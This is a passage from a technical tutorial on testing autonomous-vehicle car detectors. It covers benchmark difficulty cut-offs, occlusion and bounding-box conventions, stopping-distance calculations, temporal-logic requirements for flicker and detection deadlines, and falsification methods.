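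Chang and colleagues combine violations of ranked requirements into a single score. Each requirement has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of requirements ranked below it, and the score is the sum of the weights of the violated requirements. If each of the four cars in Scenario 4 had its own requirement, with the car cutting in ranked first, the weights would be 8, 4, 2 and 1. Missing the car cutting in would score 8, which is worse than the 7 for missing all three others. The tester would still need a separate requirement for false positives and would have to decide where to rank it.

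## Which cars the detector must find: occlusion, truncation, size and distance

Recall and F1 count missed cars, so they depend on which cars the tester requires the detector to find. Most street scenes contain cars that are tiny, far away, half hidden behind a van or cut off by the edge of the image. If the tester requires all of them, a falsification search will mostly return scenes with barely visible cars. If the tester excuses too many, a scene can pass even though the detector missed a car that the vehicle could hit.

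### KITTI's three levels

KITTI sorts cars by their height in the image, by how much other objects hide them, and by how much of them lies outside the image. cvlibs lists the limits:

| Level | Minimum height of the box | Greatest occlusion | Greatest truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | difficult to see | 50% |

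The benchmark ranks detectors by their results at the moderate level. It gives the hard results only for reference, because people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes at that level, which limits recall to about 98%. The leading entry has an average precision of 98.6% at the easy level, 98.1% at moderate and 93.2% at hard.

KITTI's occlusion levels are human judgements, which makes them difficult to reproduce in a simulator. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, rebuilt five KITTI videos in a game engine. They call the original occlusion labels subjective and say that many borderline cars are labelled inconsistently. For each simulated car, they divided the number of visible pixels by the area of the box around the whole car. They then set a separate limit for each video to match KITTI's labels as closely as possible, so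 no single number corresponds to "partly occluded".

A car doesn't fill its bounding box even when nothing is in front of it, so the ratio of its visible pixels to the box's area understates how much of the car is visible. If the car's outline fills 75% of the box, hiding a third of the car lowers the ratio to 50%. A tester who reads 50% as "half hidden" will excuse too many missed cars. Rendering the car alone and counting its pixels gives a better denominator.

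### From pixels to metres

A minimum height in pixels is also a maximum distance. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, a car of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

h = f × H / Z

With a focal length of 721 pixels, the figure commonly used for KITTI's cameras, a car 1.5 metres high is 40 pixels tall at 27 metres and 25 pixels tall at 43 metres. The cutoff distance also depends on the type of car. A sports car 1.2 metres high falls below the moderate level's 25-pixel minimum at 35 metres, and a van 2 metres high does so at 58 metres.

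With a sharper camera, the same limit includes cars much further away. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, whose front camera takes images 1,920 pixels wide and covers about 50 degrees. That gives a focal length of about 2,040 pixels, so the 1.5-metre-high car is still 25 pixels tall at 122 metres.

Whether these distances are enough depends on the vehicle's speed. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at v metres per second needs v + v²/12 metres to stop. The table shows how tall the 1.5-metre-high car appears at that distance.

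| Speed | Stopping distance | Height with f = 721 | Height with f = 2,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 36 pixels | 102 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 63 m | 17 pixels | 48 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 92 m | 12 pixels | 33 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 7 pixels | 21 pixels |

With the 721-pixel camera, a test that uses the 25-pixel limit covers stopping for a stationary car only at speeds up to about 63 km/h. With the 40-pixel limit, this falls to 47 km/h. A vehicle driving at 100 km/h that first detects a stationary car at 43 metres is still moving at 87 km/h when it hits the car. Stopping for an oncoming car takes more distance. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h need 60 metres between them to stop, and at that distance the oncoming car is only 18 pixels tall.

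A pixel limit is also ambiguous if the software resizes the image. Fremont and colleagues took screenshots of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels and resized them to 1,248 by 384 for squeezeDet. If they did this without cropping, a car 100 pixels tall in the screenshot was only 32 pixels tall in the image that the network received. It passes KITTI's easy limit in the first image and fails it in the second. (The overlap threshold doesn't have this problem, because resizing changes the true and predicted boxes in the same way.)

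Under the truncation limit, a detector may not have to find a car that is very close. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is in the next lane. Its centre is 3.5 metres to the side of the camera, and its rear bumper is 1.75 metres ahead. With an image 1,242 pixels wide and the 721-pixel focal length, the camera's view extends 0.86 metres to each side for every metre ahead. Seen from above, just over half of the car is outside that view. If the tester measures truncation by volume, as Gaidon and colleagues do, the car is too truncated even for the hard level, although it could move into the vehicle's lane at any moment.

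### Cut-offs by distance and lidar returns

nuScenes and Waymo provide 3D boxes, and their limits depend on what the lidar measured. MMDetection3D, a software toolbox for 3D detection, generally treats a nuScenes box as valid only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point. The scoring software for nuScenes also leaves out cars more than 50 metres away.

Under the rules in Waymo's *3D Detection*, the company's benchmark leaves out any box without lidar points. Cars with more than five points belong to level 1, unless the data set marks them as harder. Cars with one to five points belong to level 2, and a level 2 score covers both levels. The benchmark reports separate results for distances up to 35 metres, from 35 to 50 metres, and beyond 50 metres. According to Sun and colleagues, the lidar labels stop at 75 metres. The benchmark in Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* scores detections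 out to 150 metres.

Requiring at least one lidar point sets a different limit in each data set, because the sensors differ. Sun and colleagues count an average of 177,000 points per frame in Waymo's data and 34,000 in nuScenes. A distant car may therefore have several points in one data set and none in the other.

Lidar-based cut-offs work poorly for camera tests. Waymo's annotators labelled the camera images separately and included every visible vehicle, whether or not the lidar had detected it. This produced 9.0 million vehicle boxes, compared with 6.1 million in the lidar data. Some vehicles appear in two cameras and are counted twice, but the cameras don't cover the area behind the recording car, which the lidar does. The lidar-based ground truth evidently omits many cars that a camera can see.

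Benchmarks use these cut-offs mainly because people find distant cars hard to label. Carnegie Mellon University's *Implementation* (2021), a page about a project on detecting distant objects, explains that a 3D box is hard to draw around a car with few or no lidar returns, and that established data sets lack a significant number of labels for distant objects. This reason doesn't apply in a simulator, which has the exact position of every car at any distance. A tester who copies a benchmark's cut-off into a simulation therefore needs another reason for it.

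### Limits written into the scenario

A Scenic program can exclude cars that are hard to detect before the simulator renders anything. In the 2019 version, every object must by default be visible from the ego vehicle, meaning that some part of its bounding box lies within the ego vehicle's viewing angle and viewing distance. The default distance is 50 metres, but a program can change it, and the traffic-jam scenario of Fremont and colleagues uses 60. The 1.5-metre-high car can meet this requirement at 50 metres, where it would be 22 pixels tall with the 721-pixel focal length, too small for a miss to count at any KITTI difficulty level. A car with only one corner in view also meets the requirement.

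The traffic-island scenario of Kim and colleagues is much stricter, because the other car must be wholly inside the field of view and 5 to 20 metres away. With the same focal length, a 1.5-metre-high car would be 54 to 216 pixels tall, well above the minimum for KITTI's easy level. A minimum size would therefore have removed few, if any, of the failing scenes.

A car can be "wholly inside the field of view" and still be partly hidden. Kim and colleagues impose this requirement on both cars in their junction scenario, which they designed so that one car hides part of the other. The 2019 visibility check tests only angle and distance, not whether anything blocks the view.

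A program can therefore generate a car that is completely hidden from the camera. Fremont and colleagues' overlapping-car scenario puts the second car 4 to 10 metres beyond the first and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side. Suppose the rear of the first car is 6 metres straight ahead, the rear of the second is 16 metres away and 1.25 metres to the side, and both cars are 1.8 metres wide. At 16 metres, the first car blocks the view out to 0.9 × 16/6 = 2.4 metres on each side. The second car extends only to 1.25 + 0.9 = 2.15 metres, so it is completely hidden if the cars are equally tall and the camera is no higher than their roofs. A detector that reports only the visible car has an F1 of 0.667 and fails Kim and colleagues' rule. The image then counts as a counterexample, although a detector could pass only by guessing that the second car was there.

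Scenic 3.0 now accounts for obstructions when it checks visibility, but it no longer requires objects to be visible by default. A tester who moves an old scenario to this version has to add that requirement, or the scenes may contain cars that are out of range or behind the camera.

The new check traces rays from the viewing object. According to Scenic's *Visibility System*, an object counts as visible if any ray reaches it without first hitting something that blocks the view. The check can miss a partly exposed car if it traces too few rays, while at one ray per camera pixel, a car can count as visible because of a single exposed pixel. The check is good for removing completely hidden cars, but the tester still has to decide how much of a car must be visible before the detector has to find it.

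### Boxes around partly hidden cars

If the tester requires the detector to find a partly hidden car, the true box could still surround either the whole car or only the visible part. Suppose a van hides 60% of a car's width, and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible 40%. If the true box surrounds the whole car, the IoU is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the car counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false positive.

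More generally, if the van hides a vertical strip at one side of the car and the true box surrounds the whole car, a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU equal to the visible share of the width. That box passes at 0.5 if at least half the width is visible, and at 0.7 if at least 70% is. If the boxes are reversed, so that the detector draws the whole car and the true box surrounds only the visible 40%, the IoU is again 0.4.

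Data sets differ in whether a box covers the whole car or only its visible part. Gaidon and colleagues project the whole 3D box into the image, so the resulting box also includes part of anything in front of the car. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016), in *Driving in the Matrix*, built boxes from visible pixels in Grand Theft Auto V. The game supplied loose boxes for objects near the player. Their software found the pixels that the game had marked as vehicles, used depth to separate overlapping cars, and tightened the boxes to fit. Waymo's data set offers both kinds. Its annotators drew tight boxes in the camera images, and researchers can also project the 3D boxes to get boxes around whole cars.

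A box around the whole car is more useful to a planner, because the hidden part also takes up room on the road. But the detector has to guess how far the car extends, and the image may show little more than a bumper. A box around the visible part is a fairer test of what the detector can find in the image.

The worst choice is to train a detector on boxes around only the visible part of each car and test it on boxes around the whole car, or the reverse, because many heavily hidden cars will then count as missed however well the detector works. A simulator can supply both kinds of box, so the tester can calculate the IoU with each. If a car counts as missed with only one kind, the detector did respond to it, and the car should not be listed as overlooked.

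### Deleting a hidden car or ignoring it

If a tester excuses a car by deleting it from the ground truth, a correct box on that car becomes a false positive. Suppose a scene has one car in plain view and one that is 60% hidden. The ground truth uses whole-car boxes, and the detector draws good boxes on the cars it finds. The verdicts are the same under the 0.75 rule and the F1 rule.

| Treatment of the hidden car | Detector finds both cars | Detector finds only the car in plain view |
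|---|---|---|
| Required | 2 true positives: pass | 1 true positive, 1 miss: fail |
| Deleted | 1 true positive, 1 false positive: fail | 1 true positive: pass |
| Ignored | 1 true positive: pass | 1 true positive: pass |

If the tester deletes a car from the ground truth, a detector that finds the car fails, while a worse one that misses it passes. KITTI's scoring program had the same kind of error with small cars until 2017. A falsification search that uses such a rule would look for scenes where the detector finds deleted cars.

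An ignore rule keeps the hidden car in the ground truth, marks it as optional, and drops any predicted box that matches it. The program should match boxes to the required cars first. Otherwise a box on the front car might match the optional car behind it, and the front car would count as missed. The usual overlap threshold is too strict for optional cars, because a box around the visible 40% of one would still count as a false positive. As with "don't care" areas, the tester can instead use the share of the predicted box that lies inside the optional car's box, which is 100% in this example.

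Making a car optional can also cause a scene to fail that would otherwise pass. Suppose a scene has four cars, and the detector finds three of them, including one that is mostly hidden. Recall is 0.75, so the scene passes the 0.75 rule. If the tester makes the hidden car optional, the detector has found two of three required cars, and the scene fails with a recall of 0.67. This can't happen if the rule is that the detector must find every required car, because making a car optional never adds a miss.

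### Two results for overlapping cars

Fremont and colleagues ran their test on overlapping cars twice, with different training images, and the results seem to contradict each other. Each result is an average over eight training runs.

| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Driving in the Matrix* | *Driving in the Matrix* | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| *Driving in the Matrix* | overlapping cars | 62.8% | 65.7% |
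| two cars in any position | two cars in any position | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| two cars in any position | overlapping cars | 94.6% | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, overlap appears to lower precision by 10 points and raise recall by almost 29. In the second, it barely changes precision and lowers recall by almost 14.

The two sets of images in the first comparison differ in much more than overlap. Fremont and colleagues attribute the higher recall on the overlapping scenes to the number of cars, since those scenes always have two and the *Matrix* images can have many. The labels probably contribute too. After tightening their boxes, Johnson-Roberson and colleagues added one around any remaining vehicle pixels to include cars too distant for the game's physics engine to track. A network that misses distant cars will therefore score badly on the *Matrix* images even if nothing hides the cars.

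Suppose a *Matrix* image shows eight cars, five of them tiny, and the network finds only the three large ones, for a recall of 37.5%. In the scenes with two overlapping cars, suppose it finds only the front car two thirds of the time and both cars otherwise, for a recall of 67%. The network then looks much better at finding overlapping cars than the cars in the *Matrix* image. But if the tester ignores the tiny cars, recall in the first image rises to 100%, and overlap turns out to make cars harder to find.

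Switching to average precision doesn't solve the problem. A detector trained on the *Matrix* images had an average precision of 36.1% on the *Matrix* test set and 61.7% on the overlapping cars.

The second experiment measures the effect of overlap better, because every scene has exactly two cars. A recall of 95.7% means about 9 missed cars per 100 scenes, and 82.1% means about 36. The real effect may be slightly larger, because the general two-car scenes also contain some overlapping cars.

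The second experiment also casts doubt on what the first seems to show about precision. On overlapping cars, the network trained on two-car scenes had a precision of 94.6%, while the one trained on *Matrix* images had 62.8%. Overlap alone can't explain such a low figure, so the training images must be a large part of the cause. The network may have learned from the *Matrix* images to draw boxes around only the visible part of a car. If the labels in the overlapping scenes surround whole cars, many of those boxes would count as false positives even though they fit what is visible.

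Retraining produced similarly contradictory results. When the researchers replaced 5% of the *Matrix* training images with overlapping cars, precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, but recall rose only from 65.7% to 67.3%. When they replaced 30% of the two-car images, recall rose from 82.1% to 90.1%, but precision rose only from 94.6% to 96.0%. The first result suggests that the replacement images mainly reduce false positives, and the second that they mainly help the network find hidden cars.

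### Whether to excuse hard cars

Benchmarks excuse detectors from finding far more cars than the usual argument justifies. That argument is that nobody could have seen the car, which is convincing when the car is completely hidden. But people recognised about 98% of the cars at KITTI's hard level, and a tester who adopts the moderate level still excuses the detector from finding any car that only the hard level includes.

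Computing time is another argument for limiting range. *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (Peri, 2023) found that limiting a lidar detector's range is the most effective single way to trade accuracy for speed. According to the paper, this implies that detectors should "give up" on distant objects to save computing time, although it also combines detectors specialised for different ranges to avoid doing so blindly. A shorter range may do little harm in town, where a vehicle can stop within 30 metres, but the trade looks poor on a motorway. At 100 km/h, responding a tenth of a second sooner saves 2.8 metres, while a range of 50 metres is 42 metres shorter than the stopping distance.

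The argument for requiring the detector to find hard-to-see cars is that the vehicle can still hit them. At 100 km/h, a stationary car 92 metres ahead matters even if it is only 12 pixels tall in the image. If no detector could reliably find a car at that size, the camera isn't good enough for that speed, and a test that doesn't count the miss won't reveal the problem.

Size and distance are poor reasons to excuse a detector for missing a car that the vehicle could reach before stopping. The amount of the car that is visible is a better reason, and a simulator can measure it exactly. A tester could require the detector to find every car within stopping distance that has enough visible pixels for a person to recognise it. The tester should list separately the cars within that distance that have too few visible pixels, because they show that the camera is too limited or the vehicle is travelling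 too fast.

Completely hidden cars belong on neither list. A careful driver slows down where a parked van could hide a car, and whether the vehicle does the same depends on its planner. The detector's task begins when part of the car comes into view, and a test that uses an image sequence can set a deadline for detection, measured from that moment.

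## Failures over time: flicker, late detection and changing labels

Image sequences can reveal differences between detectors that score equally well on still images. Suppose two detectors run on the same 50 frames of one car, at 10 frames a second, and each misses the car in 10 frames. The first flickers, missing every fifth frame, while the second misses ten frames in a row. Both have a recall of 0.8, and a tester who scored each frame separately would get ten counterexamples from each. But an ego vehicle driving at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres during each of the first detector's misses, and about 14 metres during the second detector's one-second gap.

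The miss rate alone doesn't show how long the gaps are. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so whatever causes a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next. This makes long gaps more likely than they would be if misses were random. A detector that missed 10% of frames purely at random would have a one in ten billion chance of missing any given ten in a row.

### How a tracker bridges a gap

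Many vehicles pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links boxes across frames, gives each object an ID and fills in missing boxes. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to fill in a missing box. The tracker keeps up to five recent boxes for each object, averages the change from one to the next, and adds that average to the last box. If the centre of a car's box was at 400, 404, 408, 412 and 416 pixels, the tracker puts the centre of the missing box at 420.

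Predicting a car's position through missed detections works while its motion stays steady. Suppose the car ahead starts braking at 6 metres per second squared just as the detector loses it. A tracker that assumes constant speed puts the car 3 centimetres too far ahead after a tenth of a second, but 3 metres too far ahead after a full second. The tracker can therefore hide a tenth-of-a-second flicker almost completely, but not a one-second gap.

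A tracker can also delay detection. Boxes that last only a few frames are often false positives, so Chen and colleagues report an object only after tracking it for about ten frames. This removes brief false positives, but at 10 frames a second it also delays the report of a real car by about a second. A tester has to decide whether to apply a multi-frame rule to the detector's boxes, which show what the network missed, or to the tracker's output, which shows what the planner received.

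### Requirements as formulas

A phrase such as "keeps its label" is open to interpretation, so some researchers write requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Timed Quality Temporal Logic can refer to each object's ID, class and confidence in different frames. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, adds the areas and overlaps of boxes. The formulas below use these symbols:

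| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | in this frame and every later one |
| ◇ | in this frame or some later one |
| ∀Id@x | for every object Id in the current frame, which x marks |
| ∃Id | for at least one object Id in the current frame |
| F − x | number of frames since x |
| τ − x | number of seconds since x |
| C(Id) | the object's class, as a number (0 if it has none yet) |
| ∧, ∨, ¬, ⇒ | and, or, not, "if … then" |

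One of their requirements is that a new object gets a class within a second and then keeps it until it disappears. The part about keeping the class is

□ ∀Id₁@x. ( C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀Id₂. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₂) = C(Id₁) ) )

Read from left to right, the formula applies to every frame (□) and every object in it (∀Id₁@x). If the object has a class (C(Id₁) > 0), then in every later frame (□ with F − x ≥ 1), any object with the same ID (Id₂ = Id₁) must have the same class. If no object has that ID any more, the formula holds because there is nothing to compare.

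Another requirement is that objects persist from frame to frame:

□ ∀Id₁@x. □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃Id₂. Id₂ = Id₁ )

For every object in every frame, each of the next two frames that comes within a second (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) must contain an object with the same ID (∃Id₂. Id₂ = Id₁). Both detectors in the opening example fail this rule. The formula printed by Hekmatnejad and colleagues adds a condition that limits the check to objects absent from the previous frame. With that condition both detectors pass, because the rule then covers only the first three frames after each appearance, and a car can drop out later for any length of time without violating it.

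For cases where a strict rule asks too much, they suggest requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. Let D mean that the detector found the car and gave it the right class. One way to write the rule is

□ x. ( ¬D ⇒ □ ( 1 ≤ F − x ≤ 4 ⇒ D ) )

The formula applies to every frame (□) and labels that frame x. If the detector got the car wrong in frame x (¬D), it must get the car right in each of the next four frames (1 ≤ F − x ≤ 4 ⇒ D), so any five frames in a row contain at most one error. The flickering detector passes, and the one with the long gap fails. But "four frames in five" could also mean 80% of the whole sequence, and both detectors pass under that reading.

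### A cyclist relabelled as a pedestrian

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked their formulas on six consecutive KITTI frames, using boxes from squeezeDet. At the 25 frames a second that they assume, the frames span a fifth of a second. In most of them, the detector drew a wide box on a cyclist, and in some it also drew a narrow box inside the wide one:

| Frame | Wide box (about 200 pixels) | Narrow box (about 110 pixels) |
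|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.75 | pedestrian, 0.63 |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.57 | none |
| 2 | pedestrian, 0.65 | none |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.59 | pedestrian, 0.72 |
| 4 | none | pedestrian, 0.80 |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.62 | pedestrian, 0.68 |

The numbers after the labels are confidence scores. The sequence violates the rule that an object must keep its class, because the wide box's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian in frame 2. The boxes in frames 1 and 2 have an IoU of 0.76, so they belong to the same object.

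In frame 4, the wide box disappeared and the researchers, who assigned the IDs by hand, gave its ID to the narrow box. The frame therefore wrongly appears to show a second relabelling. A formula about classes is only as reliable as the IDs, because a tracking mistake can look like a classification mistake. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this by matching boxes to the true objects in each frame.

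The sequence also fails the relaxed rule because the cyclist label is missing in two of the first five frames. Still, each error lasts 0.04 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 56 centimetres. A tracker that used the most common label from recent frames would have hidden both errors.

Deciding how much tolerance a rule needs takes judgement. In *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) give a rule for another KITTI sequence that requires any object labelled a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 to keep that label, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. SqueezeDet violated the rule because it labelled no object a cyclist in frames 84 and 85. They then relaxed the rule to accept a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. According to Arizona State University's patent on the method,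 *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, the same data satisfies the relaxed rule. But at KITTI's focal length of 721 pixels, 40 pixels corresponds to 1.1 metres at a distance of 20 metres, so a pedestrian standing beside the cyclist's path could also satisfy it.

Unstable labels do more harm if other software depends on them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported from the findings that the system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times and failed to predict her path. According to *Blind Spot*, radar first detected her 5.6 seconds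 before the impact. The system then switched her label between car, bicycle and "other", and restarted its tracking at each change. Each restart discarded her earlier positions, and a tracker needs at least two positions to estimate movement.

A test that accepted a box of any class would have counted her as detected. Changing labels were only one cause. The safety driver was watching a video, and the system failed to recognise her as a pedestrian because she wasn't near a crosswalk.

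### Deadlines for detection

Late detection calls for a rule with a clock. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, give the example that the perception system should correctly classify another road user within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. Their general formula for detection is

□ ( (W ∧ ¬D) ⇒ ◇[0, t₁] ( D ∨ ¬W ) )

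W means that the object is visible to the sensor, D means that the sensor detects it, and t₁ is the deadline. At every moment (□), if the object is visible but undetected (W ∧ ¬D), the sensor must detect it or the object must go out of view (D ∨ ¬W) within the next t₁ seconds (◇[0, t₁]). With a stricter definition of "visible", the t₁ seconds start later. Under a companion requirement, a detection is good enough only if the error in the object's position is below a set limit.

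This formula limits gaps but doesn't require the detector to keep finding the object. With a deadline of half a second at 10 frames a second, a detector that finds a car in every sixth frame passes, although its recall is about 17%. A tester who wants steady detection can also apply the four-in-five rule from the first detection onward.

The right deadline depends on distance and speed. Suppose a stationary car comes into view at a distance d, and the vehicle is driving at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It has to start braking within

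d/v − v/(2a)

seconds. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 1.7 seconds for a car 40 metres away, 1 second at 30 metres and 0.3 seconds at 20 metres. A fixed one-second deadline uses up all the available time at 30 metres, leaving none for planning, and at 20 metres it passes detections that come too late to stop.

Tuncali and colleagues tested the detection requirement in simulation with a camera and the squeezeDet detector. A pedestrian stepped out in front of a parked car, timed so that the vehicle was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly ahead. They varied the speeds, the vehicle's position in its lane, the parked car's model and colour, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. In their still examples, combinations of such changes affected what the detector found. With a blue car and blue trousers, it found both the car and the pedestrian.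 With both in white, it found only the pedestrian, and with a different white car, it found only the car.

They covered such combinations without trying them all by using a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of any two or three chosen settings. Of its 195 tests, 65 violated the detection requirement. They then ran up to 300 more simulations, starting from the tests that had passed by the smallest margin, and found 8 more violations. The researchers chose difficult ranges, so the one-third failure rate isn't an estimate for ordinary driving. The number of violations also depends directly on the detection deadline, which they don't state.

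### Checks that need no ground truth

The formulas about IDs and classes compare a detector's output only with its own earlier output, so a tester can apply them to unlabelled recordings of drives. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues did this in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, running Timed Quality Temporal Logic checks on the output of squeezeDet and YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, missed and misclassified objects were the most common errors, and phantoms were also common.

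PerceMon, a tool from Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), runs such checks while the detector is working. They connected it to CARLA, with YOLO as the detector and DeepSORT as the tracker, and simulated a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. It monitored two requirements:

- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and isn't near the edge of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.
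- Each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area.

The experiments in *PerceMon* measure computing time, which stayed below a millisecond per frame with ten objects. That is fast enough to run in a moving vehicle, but the paper gives no count of violations, so it doesn't show how many real errors the checks catch.

Both requirements can flag correct output. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image may go from invisible to obvious in one frame. And if the vehicle turns a corner at 30 degrees a second, then at 10 frames a second and with the 721-pixel focal length, everything near the centre of the image shifts by about 38 pixels per frame. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 20 metres is 18 pixels wide, so two perfect boxes in neighbouring frames wouldn't overlap.

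Cars that really disappear from view cause a similar problem. Hekmatnejad and colleagues handle it with a rule that an object detected with high confidence may vanish far from the image's edge only if another object hides it. They used this rule to check KITTI's tracking labels and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 sequences. The rule can still raise a false alarm when a car passes behind a wall or a hedge, because the detector doesn't report walls or hedges.

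The more serious weakness is that consistency checks miss errors that never change. A detector that returns no boxes satisfies every rule that begins "for every object in the frame", and so does one that always labels a certain cyclist as a pedestrian.

A recent score makes the problem easy to see. Geng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PTC-IoU*, use consistency to decide which frames a roadside camera should send to a stronger detector. Part of their score compares the confidence that two neighbouring frames share with the total:

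persistence = C / (S₁ + S₂ − C)

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the confidences in the first and second frames, and C is the sum of the lower confidence from each matched pair of boxes. In their example, the detector gives one car a confidence of 0.9 in the first frame and 0.7 in the second. It detects another car with a confidence of 0.8 in the first frame but misses it in the second. The table adds three variations.

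| What happens to the second car | Persistence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds it in both frames, at 0.8 | 0.88 |
| The detector finds it, then loses it | 0.41 |
| The detector finds it, then it drives out of view | 0.41 |
| The detector misses it in both frames | 0.78 |

A detector that misses the car twice scores much better than one that finds it once. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors can score highly. Their full score, which also includes how clearly the boxes match and how smoothly they move, is still somewhat useful for choosing which frames to give to a stronger detector. On one set of roadside videos, the weak detector alone had an average precision of 0.636. Using the stronger detector's results for 30% of the frames raised this to 0.670 when the frames were chosen at random and 0.680 when they were chosen by the score. On aerial videos, random selection gave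 0.184, the score gave 0.214 and a trained predictor gave 0.231.

Some consistency scores even give a better rating to the more dangerous of the two detectors in the opening example. Chen and colleagues count the missing boxes inside each track, which penalises the flickering detector. But if the tracker drops a lost car after five frames, the one-second gap splits the track in two, and neither part has a missing box. A tester using a simulator has little reason to accept these limits, because they know where the car was during the gap. Checks without ground truth are more useful for finding suspicious moments in real recordings, which someone can then review or rebuild in simulation.

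### Which counterexamples vanish and which appear

Here are five made-up results for one car that stays visible for 50 frames at 10 frames a second. The deadline column uses Tuncali and colleagues' formula with t₁ set to half a second.

| What the detector does | Failing still images | Recall at least 0.75 | Four in any five frames | Half-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every fifth frame, starting with the first | 10 | pass | pass | pass |
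| Misses two frames in a row, once | 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Misses ten frames in a row, once | 10 | pass | fail | fail |
| Misses the first eight frames | 8 | pass | fail | fail |
| Finds the car only in frames 2, 8, 14 and so on up to 50 | 41 | fail | fail | pass |

None of the flickering detector's ten still-image counterexamples counts as a failure under any of the multi-frame rules. The detector that needs 0.8 seconds to find the car has fewer failing images but fails both the four-in-five rule and the deadline. A tester who has a still-image counterexample can classify it in the same way by running the scene from half a second before that moment to half a second after it and checking whether the error lasts.

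Multi-frame rules also produce counterexamples that no still-image test would find. Suppose a scene has five cars, and the detector misses one in each frame. Every frame passes the 0.75 rule and the F1 rule, because both allow one miss among five cars. If the misses rotate among the cars, each car is missed in one frame out of five, so all of them pass the four-in-five rule. If the detector misses the same car in all 50 frames, every frame still passes, but that car fails any rule applied to each car across frames.

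IoU can hide errors in box position in the same way. Suppose the box on a car 1.8 metres wide alternates between 18 centimetres too far left and 18 centimetres too far right from one frame to the next. The IoU is 0.82 in every frame, which passes even at a threshold of 0.7. But software that estimates speed from two neighbouring frames would calculate that the car is moving sideways at 3.6 metres per second, in alternating directions. A steady error of 18 centimetres to the left gives the same IoU and no false movement. Averaging over five boxes, as the tracker of Chen and colleagues does, cancels most of the swing.

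For a falsification search, the longest gap in each sequence is a more useful graded score than the number of bad frames, which is the same for both detectors in the opening example. Afterwards, the tester can also compare the longest gap with any deadline.

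## When a detection failure causes a collision

A deadline for detection depends on a calculation of how soon the vehicle has to brake. A tester can check that calculation by running the detector in a simulated vehicle and seeing whether it crashes. But simulating a whole drive for every detector error is slow, and many errors don't change the outcome. Compositional falsification, a 2017 method by Dreossi and colleagues, saves time by first working out where an error could matter.

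### Measuring how close a drive came to a violation

The requirement in their main study is that the vehicle never touches the obstacle ahead. With □ again meaning "always", this is

□ ( distance > 0 )

The robustness of a requirement is a number that is positive if a drive meets the requirement and negative if the drive violates it. For this requirement, robustness is the smallest distance between the vehicle and the obstacle during the drive. If the vehicle stops 3 metres short of the obstacle, robustness is 3. If the requirement were to stay more than 5 metres away, robustness for the same drive would be 3 − 5 = −2.

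Longer requirements follow similar rules. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, "not A" reverses the sign, and "always A" takes the lowest value over time. Under "always A", the worst moment therefore sets the score for the whole drive, which is appropriate for collisions.

### Finding the conditions where an error can matter

Compositional falsification has five steps:

1. Replace the detector with a perfect one and find the starting conditions, such as speed and distance, from which the vehicle meets the requirement.
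2. Replace it with one that is always wrong and repeat the analysis.
3. Select the conditions that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Run the real network on images that match this region and look for mistakes.
5. Simulate the full vehicle with each mistake. If robustness is negative, the mistake is a counterexample for the whole system. If not, update the region and continue.

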